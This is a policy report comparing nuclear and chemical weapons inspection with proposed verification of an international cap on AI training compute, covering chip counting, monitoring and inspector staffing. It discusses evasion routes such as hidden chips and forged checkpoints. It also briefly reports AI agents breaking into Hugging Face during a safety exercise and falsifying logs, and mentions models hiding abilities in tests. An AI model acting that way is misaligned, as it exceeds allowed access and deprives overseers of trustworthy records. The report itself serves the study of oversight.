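Besides its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, the IAEA uses a network of 26 qualified laboratories belonging to 13 countries and the European Commission. Some analyse samples of nuclear material, and others environmental samples. A government might want its laboratory to hide evidence against an ally or invent evidence against a rival, and an honest laboratory might accidentally contaminate a sample.

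The code that replaces the country's name on each sample makes it harder for a laboratory to cheat, but an experienced chemist might recognise an unusual mixture of isotopes and guess its source. Inspectors usually take several wipes at each place, so the agency can also send some to a second laboratory in another country. Two laboratories owned by rival governments are unlikely to agree on a false result.

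The agency can also add control samples whose contents it knows. Suppose a laboratory secretly reports one in five suspicious samples as clean. If the agency includes ten suspicious-looking controls during the year, and the laboratory can't tell them from real samples, there is an 89 per cent chance that it will report at least one of them as clean. But the controls may never expose a laboratory that hides evidence only when it recognises a particular country's material, so the second laboratory is better protection against that.

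To catch honest errors, the IAEA regularly sends the same materials to several laboratories and compares their results. Laboratories also use reference materials whose composition specialists have measured very accurately. The European Commission makes one with equal numbers of atoms of four uranium isotopes. If an instrument shows 1 per cent more of one isotope than of the others, staff know the reading is wrong and can correct for the error. Gonçalves, Abousahl and Frigola report in *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme* that the agency uses such materials regularly.

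The network is short of capacity. In its January 2026 list, the IAEA asks for replacements for critical instruments, more work from existing laboratories, and new laboratories. The agency has to assess a new laboratory's methods and results before it can accept samples. UKNNL's laboratory in Preston completed this process in 2019.

### The OPCW's exams for laboratories

Like the IAEA, the OPCW has its own laboratory but sends most samples from investigations to national ones. Its director-general has designated more than 20 of these, including laboratories in the United States, Russia and China, and they must keep passing proficiency tests. Some analyse soil, water and other environmental samples, and others can analyse blood and urine.

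In a typical environmental test, a laboratory receives samples containing small amounts of chemicals related to weapons, along with harmless substances that make them harder to find. It has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals and show the evidence for each. To qualify, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B in three consecutive tests. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there, because a false accusation could start an international crisis. If a designated laboratory's results become too weak, it can't receive real samples until it qualifies again.

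These tests give other governments a clear reason to trust a laboratory's competence. They don't show that the laboratory would be honest in a real case, since the staff know they are taking a test. To check honesty, the OPCW relies on hidden control samples and on splitting real samples between at least two laboratories.

One of these control samples caused a dispute in April 2018. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, in samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Britain. The OPCW explained that its staff had put an ingredient of BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories. The laboratory had correctly detected the ingredient, but Russia had obtained part of a confidential result and presented it as evidence about the attack.

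In the same month, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government said the officers had planned to go next to the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. Using more laboratories gives the OPCW more independent checks on a result, but it also increases the number of places spies can target.

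### What donors choose and what they can stop

Governments choose which IAEA requests to support, so their interests affect which tools the agency gets. The main protection against this influence is that the IAEA writes the requests. Its staff rank their needs by criteria such as urgency and cost, and publish the list before donors choose from it. This makes it hard for a donor to push a useless instrument on the agency, but donors can still leave an important request unsupported. In 2018, the agency told donors that it lacked €23.8 million for planned safeguards work that year and €21.9 million for the next.

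The United States has much more influence than most other donors. Members' voluntary contributions to safeguards totalled about $35 million in 2012, when American programmes were providing over $25 million a year. The United States therefore probably provided well over half, although the two figures may count equipment and other help differently.

The agency can reduce this influence by involving several countries in the same work. When it standardised its estimates of how long a state would need to process material in a secret plant, it used experts from 13 countries and the European Commission. Some came from Russia and Brazil, which had questioned the agency's State-level approach. This made it harder for one government to shape the assumptions, although all 13 countries had considerable nuclear expertise.

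National influence is hardest to detect in information about other states. The IAEA can test a radiation detector on a known piece of uranium, but it has much more difficulty telling whether a British centre has overlooked articles that support another country's explanation. Besides checking the accuracy of the articles they receive, IAEA analysts therefore need to run their own searches and compare sources from several countries.

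Governments can also stop providing support. The IAEA advertises "no annual commitments" as a benefit for governments considering a programme, which makes it easier for them to join but also makes it harder for the agency to plan. At the end of June 2025, the agency had about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment and software in use, which had cost over €259 million. It expects replacement costs from the late 2020s to exceed the funding it has received for this purpose in the past.

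To make support more predictable, the IAEA wants some governments to commit to supporting particular areas, such as training or laboratories. It is also considering a fund for contributions from companies. Long-term commitments would help, though a new parliament or president could still break them. Company donations might create another conflict of interest if nuclear firms helped pay for the inspection of their own plants. The agency could limit this by refusing gifts tied to a donor's facilities, but a larger regular budget would avoid the problem.

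The American laboratories also depend on the NNSA's nonproliferation account. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the account received $2.396 billion in the 2025 financial year, and the administration requested $2.285 billion for 2026, a cut of $111.4 million, or 4.6 per cent. With prices rising by 3 per cent, its purchasing power would fall by about 7 per cent. Congress sets the final amount, so the request doesn't show what the laboratories received.

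Only part of that account helps the IAEA, since it also pays for work such as converting reactors that use highly enriched uranium. The support programme gets most of its money from a separate State Department account, so Congress could protect one and cut the other. But both matter, because the support programme often adapts research the Energy Department has already funded. A cut could also take years to affect inspectors. The enrichment monitor took ten years to develop, so if a laboratory cancelled an instrument with a similar development time in 2026, inspectors might not miss it until the mid-2030s.

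### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

Dependence on national experts did the most damage in Iraq. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had to start quickly and had little money, so governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane and gave it intelligence about possible weapons sites.

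This help made the inspections more effective. Iraq was moving documents and equipment away from inspectors, and UNSCOM wanted to know who gave the orders. From 1996 its inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to Iraqi security units during inspections. UNSCOM's leaders approved this but needed foreign intelligence services to decode and translate the recordings. The conversations could also reveal how those units protected Saddam Hussein, which was valuable to governments that wanted to overthrow him.

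In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping, using an automatic device in Baghdad. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the inspections, said that the recordings went to US intelligence and that UNSCOM received little in return. He resigned that August.

American newspapers revealed the operation in January 1999, and US officials admitted that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, *The Washington Post* reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. According to the newspaper, American technicians had hidden equipment in the relays to intercept Iraqi military communications.

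By then the inspectors had left Iraq. In December 1998 the United States and Britain had bombed about 100 targets there, including buildings used by the security units that the eavesdroppers had monitored. Ritter and others said that information collected through UNSCOM had helped to choose the targets. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied letting governments use it for their own spying. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, often to justify blocking them, and now had evidence that some of the accusations were true.

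UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC paid them from Iraq's oil revenue, so they didn't depend on their own governments for a salary. Its head, Hans Blix, also insisted that governments could give the inspectors intelligence about where to look but would get nothing in exchange.

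### Preventing it from happening again

The IAEA already had some of these protections. It employs its inspectors directly, pays them from its regular budget, and requires its staff to keep what they learn confidential even after they leave. Cost-free experts, whose governments pay for them, have the same duty. But neither a signed promise nor a UN salary stops someone who is secretly working for an intelligence service. The agency can limit the damage by giving each person only the files they need for a particular job. It could also avoid letting experts from one country run an entire system.

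Equipment needs separate protection, because inspectors had a good reason to install the monitoring network in Iraq that contained the hidden receivers. Testing equipment for weaknesses, as the IAEA does, offers some protection, especially when the testers did not help build it. For example, a European Commission laboratory developed a seal that inspectors identify by bouncing sound off a stack of randomly cut metal discs. The IAEA approved the seal after an independent assessment of its vulnerability, and inspectors have used it in Romania, Canada and Pakistan.

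A state can also examine equipment before letting inspectors install it. This gives the state some assurance that the device isn't being used to spy, but it might also help a dishonest government learn to defeat the device. Choosing at random between identical devices, as proposed for warhead inspections, would help, though the state would still learn how the design works. No examination can rule out a very small hidden component or a few malicious lines of software.

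Blix's rule was the clearest response to the scandal, but it gave intelligence services less reason to help. In 2002 and 2003 his inspectors followed up many tips from governments. Blix later said they found something at only three of the sites, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction. The United States and Britain also held back some information because they feared Iraq would learn how they had obtained it.

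## Which inspection tools carry over to an AI agreement

No international agreement limits the development of AI, so nobody has tried the inspection methods that researchers propose for one. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said these results may be close to the most that current relations allow (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In November the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and President Trump opposes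 any global regulation of AI.

To compare inspection tools, suppose states agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train an AI model without international approval. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The total number of operations used is called the training compute. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice this cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements that would ban training above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

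Training on this scale takes large numbers of specialised AI chips. Inspectors would track the chips because data and software take up very little space and electricity has many other uses. Most of their tasks would resemble work that arms control inspectors already do.

| Task | Arms control tool | Proposed AI counterpart | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of chips and other hardware | Technically simple, but no agency can demand it |
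| Count the chips | Random checks of items | Random checks of chip identifiers | Possible now; identifiers must be hard to copy |
| Monitor their use | Seals, cameras and enrichment monitors | Records signed by chips, network taps and power sensors | Some parts exist; no complete system |
| Look for undeclared sites | Satellite images, short-notice visits and intelligence | The same, plus electricity records | Works for large sites, poorly for small ones |
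| Protect secrets | Managed access and information barriers | Protected computers that release only a result | Early trials |

### Declaring and counting chips

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI counterparts. One tool is the list of nuclear material that each facility sends to the agency. A data centre could similarly give a confidential list of its chips, memory, and networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

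Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched a fuller system. States would report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make them. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal plants, or in transit between them. Having many chips anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been used for.

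To check the list, inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to show them the matching chips. An operator who couldn't produce one might claim to have just shipped it, so Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly removed 1,000. By the sampling rule that inspectors use for cans of plutonium, about 230 random checks give a 90 per cent chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing. If only 100 chips are missing, inspectors need about 2,280 checks for the same chance. At ten minutes per check, one inspector would need about five working days for 230 checks and about 48 for 2,280.

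The inspectors must also be sure that each chip is genuine, since an operator could copy an identifier onto a broken one. Honest mistakes would be common, because data centres regularly replace chips that fail. If a chip were missing, inspectors would first ask the operator about it, as they do when an item is missing from a nuclear store.

### A significant quantity measured in chips and time

A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium, however slowly a state collects it. Training is different because someone with fewer chips can run them for longer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for adding up a customer's use:

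compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and its utilisation is 40 per cent, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 1,000 such chips, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

10²⁵ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Checks for a 90% chance of finding a gap |
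|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 8 years | 2,280 |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 230 |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 22 |

The significant quantity for this cap would therefore be about 290,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. An agency would have to set together its timeliness goal and the number of missing chips it wants to detect. If inspectors came every three months, they would have three chances to detect 1,000 missing chips before the training run ended. But a state that removed 10,000 chips just after a visit could finish the run two months before the next one.

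Inspectors could avoid this problem by making a few checks all the time. Let *N* be the number of declared chips, *D* the number missing, *Q* the chip-days needed for the banned run and *r* the number of random checks a day. The run lasts *Q*/*D* days, so inspectors make *rQ*/*D* checks before it ends. Each check has a *D*/*N* chance of picking a missing chip. Multiplying the two gives the average number of gaps found, *rQ*/*N*, which doesn't depend on *D*. The chance of finding none is approximately e^(−*rQ*/*N*). Setting this to 10 per cent gives

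*r* ≈ 2.3 × *N* / *Q*

For 100,000 chips, this is about 0.8 checks a day, or 290 a year. The rate is the same whether 100 or 10,000 chips are missing, because taking more chips shortens the run but makes the loss easier to find. Inspectors would need to check twice as often to have a 90 per cent chance of finding missing chips by the time the run was half finished. They would also need access at very short notice, or the operator could return the chips before the inspectors arrived.

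The method would still be manageable at global scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them were on the list and ran at the assumed speed, inspectors would need to make about 160 checks a day, or 59,000 a year. That is about two and a half times the number of seals the IAEA verified in 2025. But with a cap of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would need to make almost 590,000 checks a year.

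### Monitoring what declared chips do

An operator can break the cap without moving any chips, so inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which deals with American export rules, proposes that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, report each customer's total compute twice a year, supported by billing and usage records. A customer could split a training run between several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

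These reports would help against a dishonest customer but not against a government that told the provider what to write. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, look for methods that would work even then. They describe six separate "layers" of verification. Three of them use technology:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chip signs a record of the code and data it used, much as an IAEA camera signs its pictures. This gives the clearest view of the work, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
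- **Network taps.** Separate devices record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether it fits the declared work. Inspectors could add some taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough version would need new networking hardware.
- **Power meters and other sensors.** Analysts compare the electricity the chips use with the amount the declared work should need. The sensors can be simple, but they measure computing only indirectly.

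Inspectors could combine the sensors with a test of the declared training run. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would randomly pick a stretch of training between two consecutive copies and repeat it on computers they trust, using the declared code and data. The result should approximately match the second copy. If a developer had invented 20 of 100 stretches, repeating ten would give a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. However, a developer might be able to forge copies that pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

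Large data centres also have the same accounting problem as large reprocessing plants. At the assumed speed, 20,000 chips can do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, or 25 times the cap. If inspectors measured this total with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a banned training run would need. They would have to cut the error to about 1.2 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an extra 10²⁵ operations with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

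Monthly accounts would reveal a fast run, since 10²⁵ operations is almost half of what those chips can do in a month. A slow run could still go undetected if the computing it used each month fell within the measurement error. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors work best when a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter much.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole group of chips at once by recording everything that passes through the group's connection to the outside world. Inspectors could then compare this raw record with the operator's declaration. The method works only for known data centres, so finding undeclared ones would require other tools.

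AI systems, as well as people, might falsify the evidence inspectors rely on. VOA reported that in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An inspection agency would need records that neither the operator nor the AI system could change.

### Inspecting a model without copying it

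Companies would worry about letting inspectors near their models, because someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas a measurement of a warhead reveals only part of its design. Inspectors therefore need something like the information barriers designed for warheads.

One version, called Confidential Computing, uses protected areas inside chips. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. Both sides can examine the program that will combine them, and only the agreed result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The pilot partners were cooperating, but an inspected state might try to break the protection.

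Another option is a small group of computers that both sides guard. Inspectors would provide and operate the machines so they could trust the result, and the developer would control every connection out of the room so the weights couldn't leave. An AI system could also carry out the inspection and then have its memory erased, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

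Each side might still suspect the other of hiding something in the equipment, as in the warhead experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, openly published designs and having both sides take apart a random sample of the devices. These precautions would be harder to apply to an advanced chip with billions of parts than to a power meter.

States might also hesitate to say where their data centres are. Baker thought this problem was manageable because nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The attacks on Iran's declared nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026 make that precedent less reassuring.

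### Looking for undeclared data centres

A state could also leave some of its existing chips off the list and install them in a secret building. Environmental sampling would do little to find them, because computation leaves no particles to collect. Inspectors would have to notice the building while it was running, or learn about it from documents or people.

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal those using more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

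The table compares what a site looks like with how long its chips would take to reach two possible caps, at the speed assumed earlier.

| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | 29 days | 8 years |
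| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and hotels | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 8 years | About 790 years |

The higher the cap, the more chips a state would need to break it. With 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, a state could break the 10²⁵ cap within a year. It would need about 80,000 chips and 80 megawatts of power to break a 10²⁷ cap in the same time. It could spread the chips over many small sites, but training across distant sites is technically harder and would involve more people.

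Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only a few hundred to about 1,300 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

Sales records can show how many chips might be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours.

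These estimates mostly assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

People may be a better source of evidence than pictures. Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. To hide a similar project, a state would have to keep a group that large quiet or manage with a much smaller one. Working with fewer people could become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

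Krawec thinks the easiest tool to copy is the IAEA's database of public information. Software searches for news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts remove irrelevant items and correct the labels. An AI version could collect patents, shipping data and reports of new models. Krawec considers it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

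### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

**Anyone with the weights can copy them.** A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. Nuclear inspectors who found stolen plutonium could measure it and put it back under seal, but once a banned training run has finished, AI inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that the developer has deleted every copy of the model. They therefore have a stronger reason than nuclear inspectors to detect a violation before it is complete.

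**Better software lowers the compute needed.** The significant quantity for plutonium has not changed for decades, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a certain ability halves every year. A training run that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, and 1,000 chips could finish it in 36 days instead of 290. An agency would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring more companies under inspection and make secret sites harder to find.

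**The same chips do permitted and banned work.** A chip can answer customers' questions and train a banned model on the same day, and look the same afterwards, whereas a nuclear plant that enriches uranium to 90 per cent leaves physical evidence. Chemical inspectors have a similar problem with factories that can switch products, but those factories need different ingredients to do so. Power use can help to distinguish training from ordinary use, though Baker and colleagues consider it too imprecise to verify detailed rules.

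**Training may be the wrong thing to limit.** A company could stay below a training cap and still run millions of copies of a dangerous model. It could also improve an existing model with a little extra training, so one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on later training. Another approach is to require safety tests before a company releases a model widely. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested, and experts would have to decide which results were acceptable.

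### What is easier about chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder, because they come in separate pieces that manufacturers can number. If the number of chips on the list and the number in storage differ by 50, measurement error can't explain the difference. Chips also don't leave residue in pipes or turn into waste that nobody can measure accurately.

AI chips also come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could watch the exits of the relevant factories, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants, and follow new chips to declared data centres. A secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely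 hard to build and much larger than a secret data centre.

The number of sites is also manageable. An agency that carried out as many inspections as the IAEA could visit each of 1,000 large data centres almost three times a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible with current methods. It notes that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring, so inspectors would still need instruments to monitor sites between visits.

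### Is verification feasible?

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. Researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. The IAEA's system grew this way, starting with research reactors. Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type of nuclear agreement he studied.

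That record is less encouraging than it looks, because it leaves out any violations that inspectors never discovered. An AI agency would probably also depend on intelligence agencies for leads on undeclared sites, as the IAEA has. And a state can withdraw from a strong inspection system, as Iran did in 2021.

Baker and colleagues offer a more technical reason for optimism. Each of their six verification layers could in principle detect a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to evade all six. They also found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and in early 2025 most of the necessary work was receiving little or no attention. In the meantime, inspectors would have to rely mainly on people, and it is unclear how many would report violations.

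The main argument against the feasibility of verification is that states could hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known facilities and track new production, but they expect finding hidden sites to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls. An agency would then be monitoring only the computing that states chose to show it. Koopmanschap and Barten did not consider legal or political obstacles, which could stop an agreement much earlier.

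Supporters can reply that the hidden stock would stop growing once inspectors tracked every new chip. The old chips would gradually fail, and the newest declared ones would be much faster. Better software would partly offset this decline by letting old chips do more, so the reply is persuasive for a high cap but much less so for a low one. On the present evidence, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of enforcing a cap near 10²⁷ operations, but a state could probably evade a cap of 10²⁵ with chips it already had.

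Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences before similar abilities spread. They don't expect any cap to work forever. The agreement would only have to delay the spread, which answers much of the objection about falling compute needs. But the inspection tools would have to be ready in time. The IAEA's enrichment monitor took about ten years to develop. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold over that period.

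## Staffing, expertise and money for an AI inspection agency

If governments agreed to cap training compute, they would need inspectors to count the chips, read the instruments and judge the results. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that inspectors would have to check. Governments would also have to decide who employs the inspectors, because people who distrust the employer may not trust the inspectors' findings.

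### Rival inspectors, a standing agency or a mix

The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missile plants. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks leaving it for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

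START I, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also kept inspectors at some sites around the clock. New START relied instead on periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that permanent teams were expensive and that the two countries had come to trust each other more. Each country also needed staff to escort the other's inspectors.

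Mutual inspection would let each government see the evidence for itself, but the inspectors would come from the country with the most to gain from stealing a model. A copied model can fit on one drive, so an inspector could carry it home, unlike the missiles at Votkinsk. Disputes could also go unresolved. New START's joint commission handled them by consensus, and by January 2023 Russia had not met the United States there since October 2021.

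A standing agency is better suited to an agreement among many countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries used inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 per cent for treaties among more countries. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

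This is modest support for an international inspectorate, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues see it as strong. Even the larger treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. The sample also averages three mechanisms per treaty, so a few detailed agreements could greatly affect the percentages.

One proposal is for a new organisation modelled on several existing ones. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is meant to keep the inspections from going unused like the OPCW's challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested.

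Inspections triggered automatically by software could overwhelm a small agency. If the software checked 100 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would trigger 52 unnecessary inspections a year. Staff would need to look into each alarm before sending inspectors, and a state could still refuse to let them in.

The United States and China could also send their own teams to each other's largest sites while an agency inspected every member country. Both would get first-hand evidence, and the agency would still have its own records if they expelled each other's teams. However, this would cost more and give rival governments more chances to steal secrets.

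### Weak enforcement

A standing agency would still depend on governments to act on its findings. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, argues that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would share this weakness. His examples include the Iran deal, which weakened when the United States left it, and Syria, which Russia protected from stronger action by the Security Council.

The problem could be worse for AI because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can both veto any Security Council measure against themselves. They would probably also have permanent seats on the agency's board. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which encourages those countries to take part but also lets them help judge their own compliance.

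Chip-making countries could punish a smaller state by refusing to sell it more chips, and they wouldn't need the Security Council to do it. This would affect the United States much less, because its companies design most of the leading AI chips.

Wasil also points out that the atomic bombings had shown governments the danger of nuclear weapons before they founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of advanced AI. He still thinks an imperfect agreement could be useful because it could give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems. He says nobody knows how long they would need, and political tensions and technical advances might leave them 10, 30 or 50 years.

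### Who has the skills

Much of the inspection work would not require AI researchers. Technicians could learn to check chip identifiers and seals, and an agency could hire engineers from the computer security industry to look for tampering with its instruments. The agency would still need experienced AI researchers to judge whether a training record was genuine or whether a model was hiding an ability during a test.

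AI researchers are the hardest staff to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The table compares four possible sources of help, including the national laboratories that support nuclear inspectors.

| Source | Pay | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
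|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | Below AI companies | Have nuclear material and secure computers, but usually not companies' unreleased models | Governments own or fund them | Experienced with classified work |
| Government AI institutes | Below AI companies | Mostly depends on companies' cooperation | Answer to one government | Can use government security rules |
| Independent evaluators | Depends on donors or clients | Depends on agreements with companies | Varies with funding and personal ties | Small organisations may be easier targets |
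| AI companies | Highest | Full access to their own models | Would be checking themselves or competitors | Protect their own secrets but might exploit a rival's |

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had roughly $10 million a year and a much smaller staff. Both institutes could support an international agency by developing tests and training inspectors, as national laboratories do for the IAEA. But China would have reason to distrust a finding that relied only on British and American institutes.

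METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known independent evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three areas of work, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors can therefore fund expertise quickly, although their priorities can also change quickly.

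Refusing company money doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from checking Anthropic. METR has also had security problems. In 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

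One of METR's studies gives an idea of how much labour this work takes. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. That is roughly 138 working days on one question at one company:

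2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days ≈ 138 days

An agency doing four such studies a year at each of six companies would need about 3,300 working days, or 15 full-time specialists working 220 days each. That is a manageable number, but the results might still be uncertain. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

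An agency could also borrow engineers from AI companies, much as the IAEA uses cost-free experts. They would know the latest methods, but they might protect a former employer or look for a competitor's secrets. The agency could bar them from inspecting recent employers and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment would have some advantages for an AI agency because the technology changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think inspection procedures would need continuous revision, since AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. But the limit would also force out people who had learned to negotiate access and preserve evidence. An agency could hire AI researchers for short terms and give experienced inspectors permanent jobs.

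### Outside checking of AI developers in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

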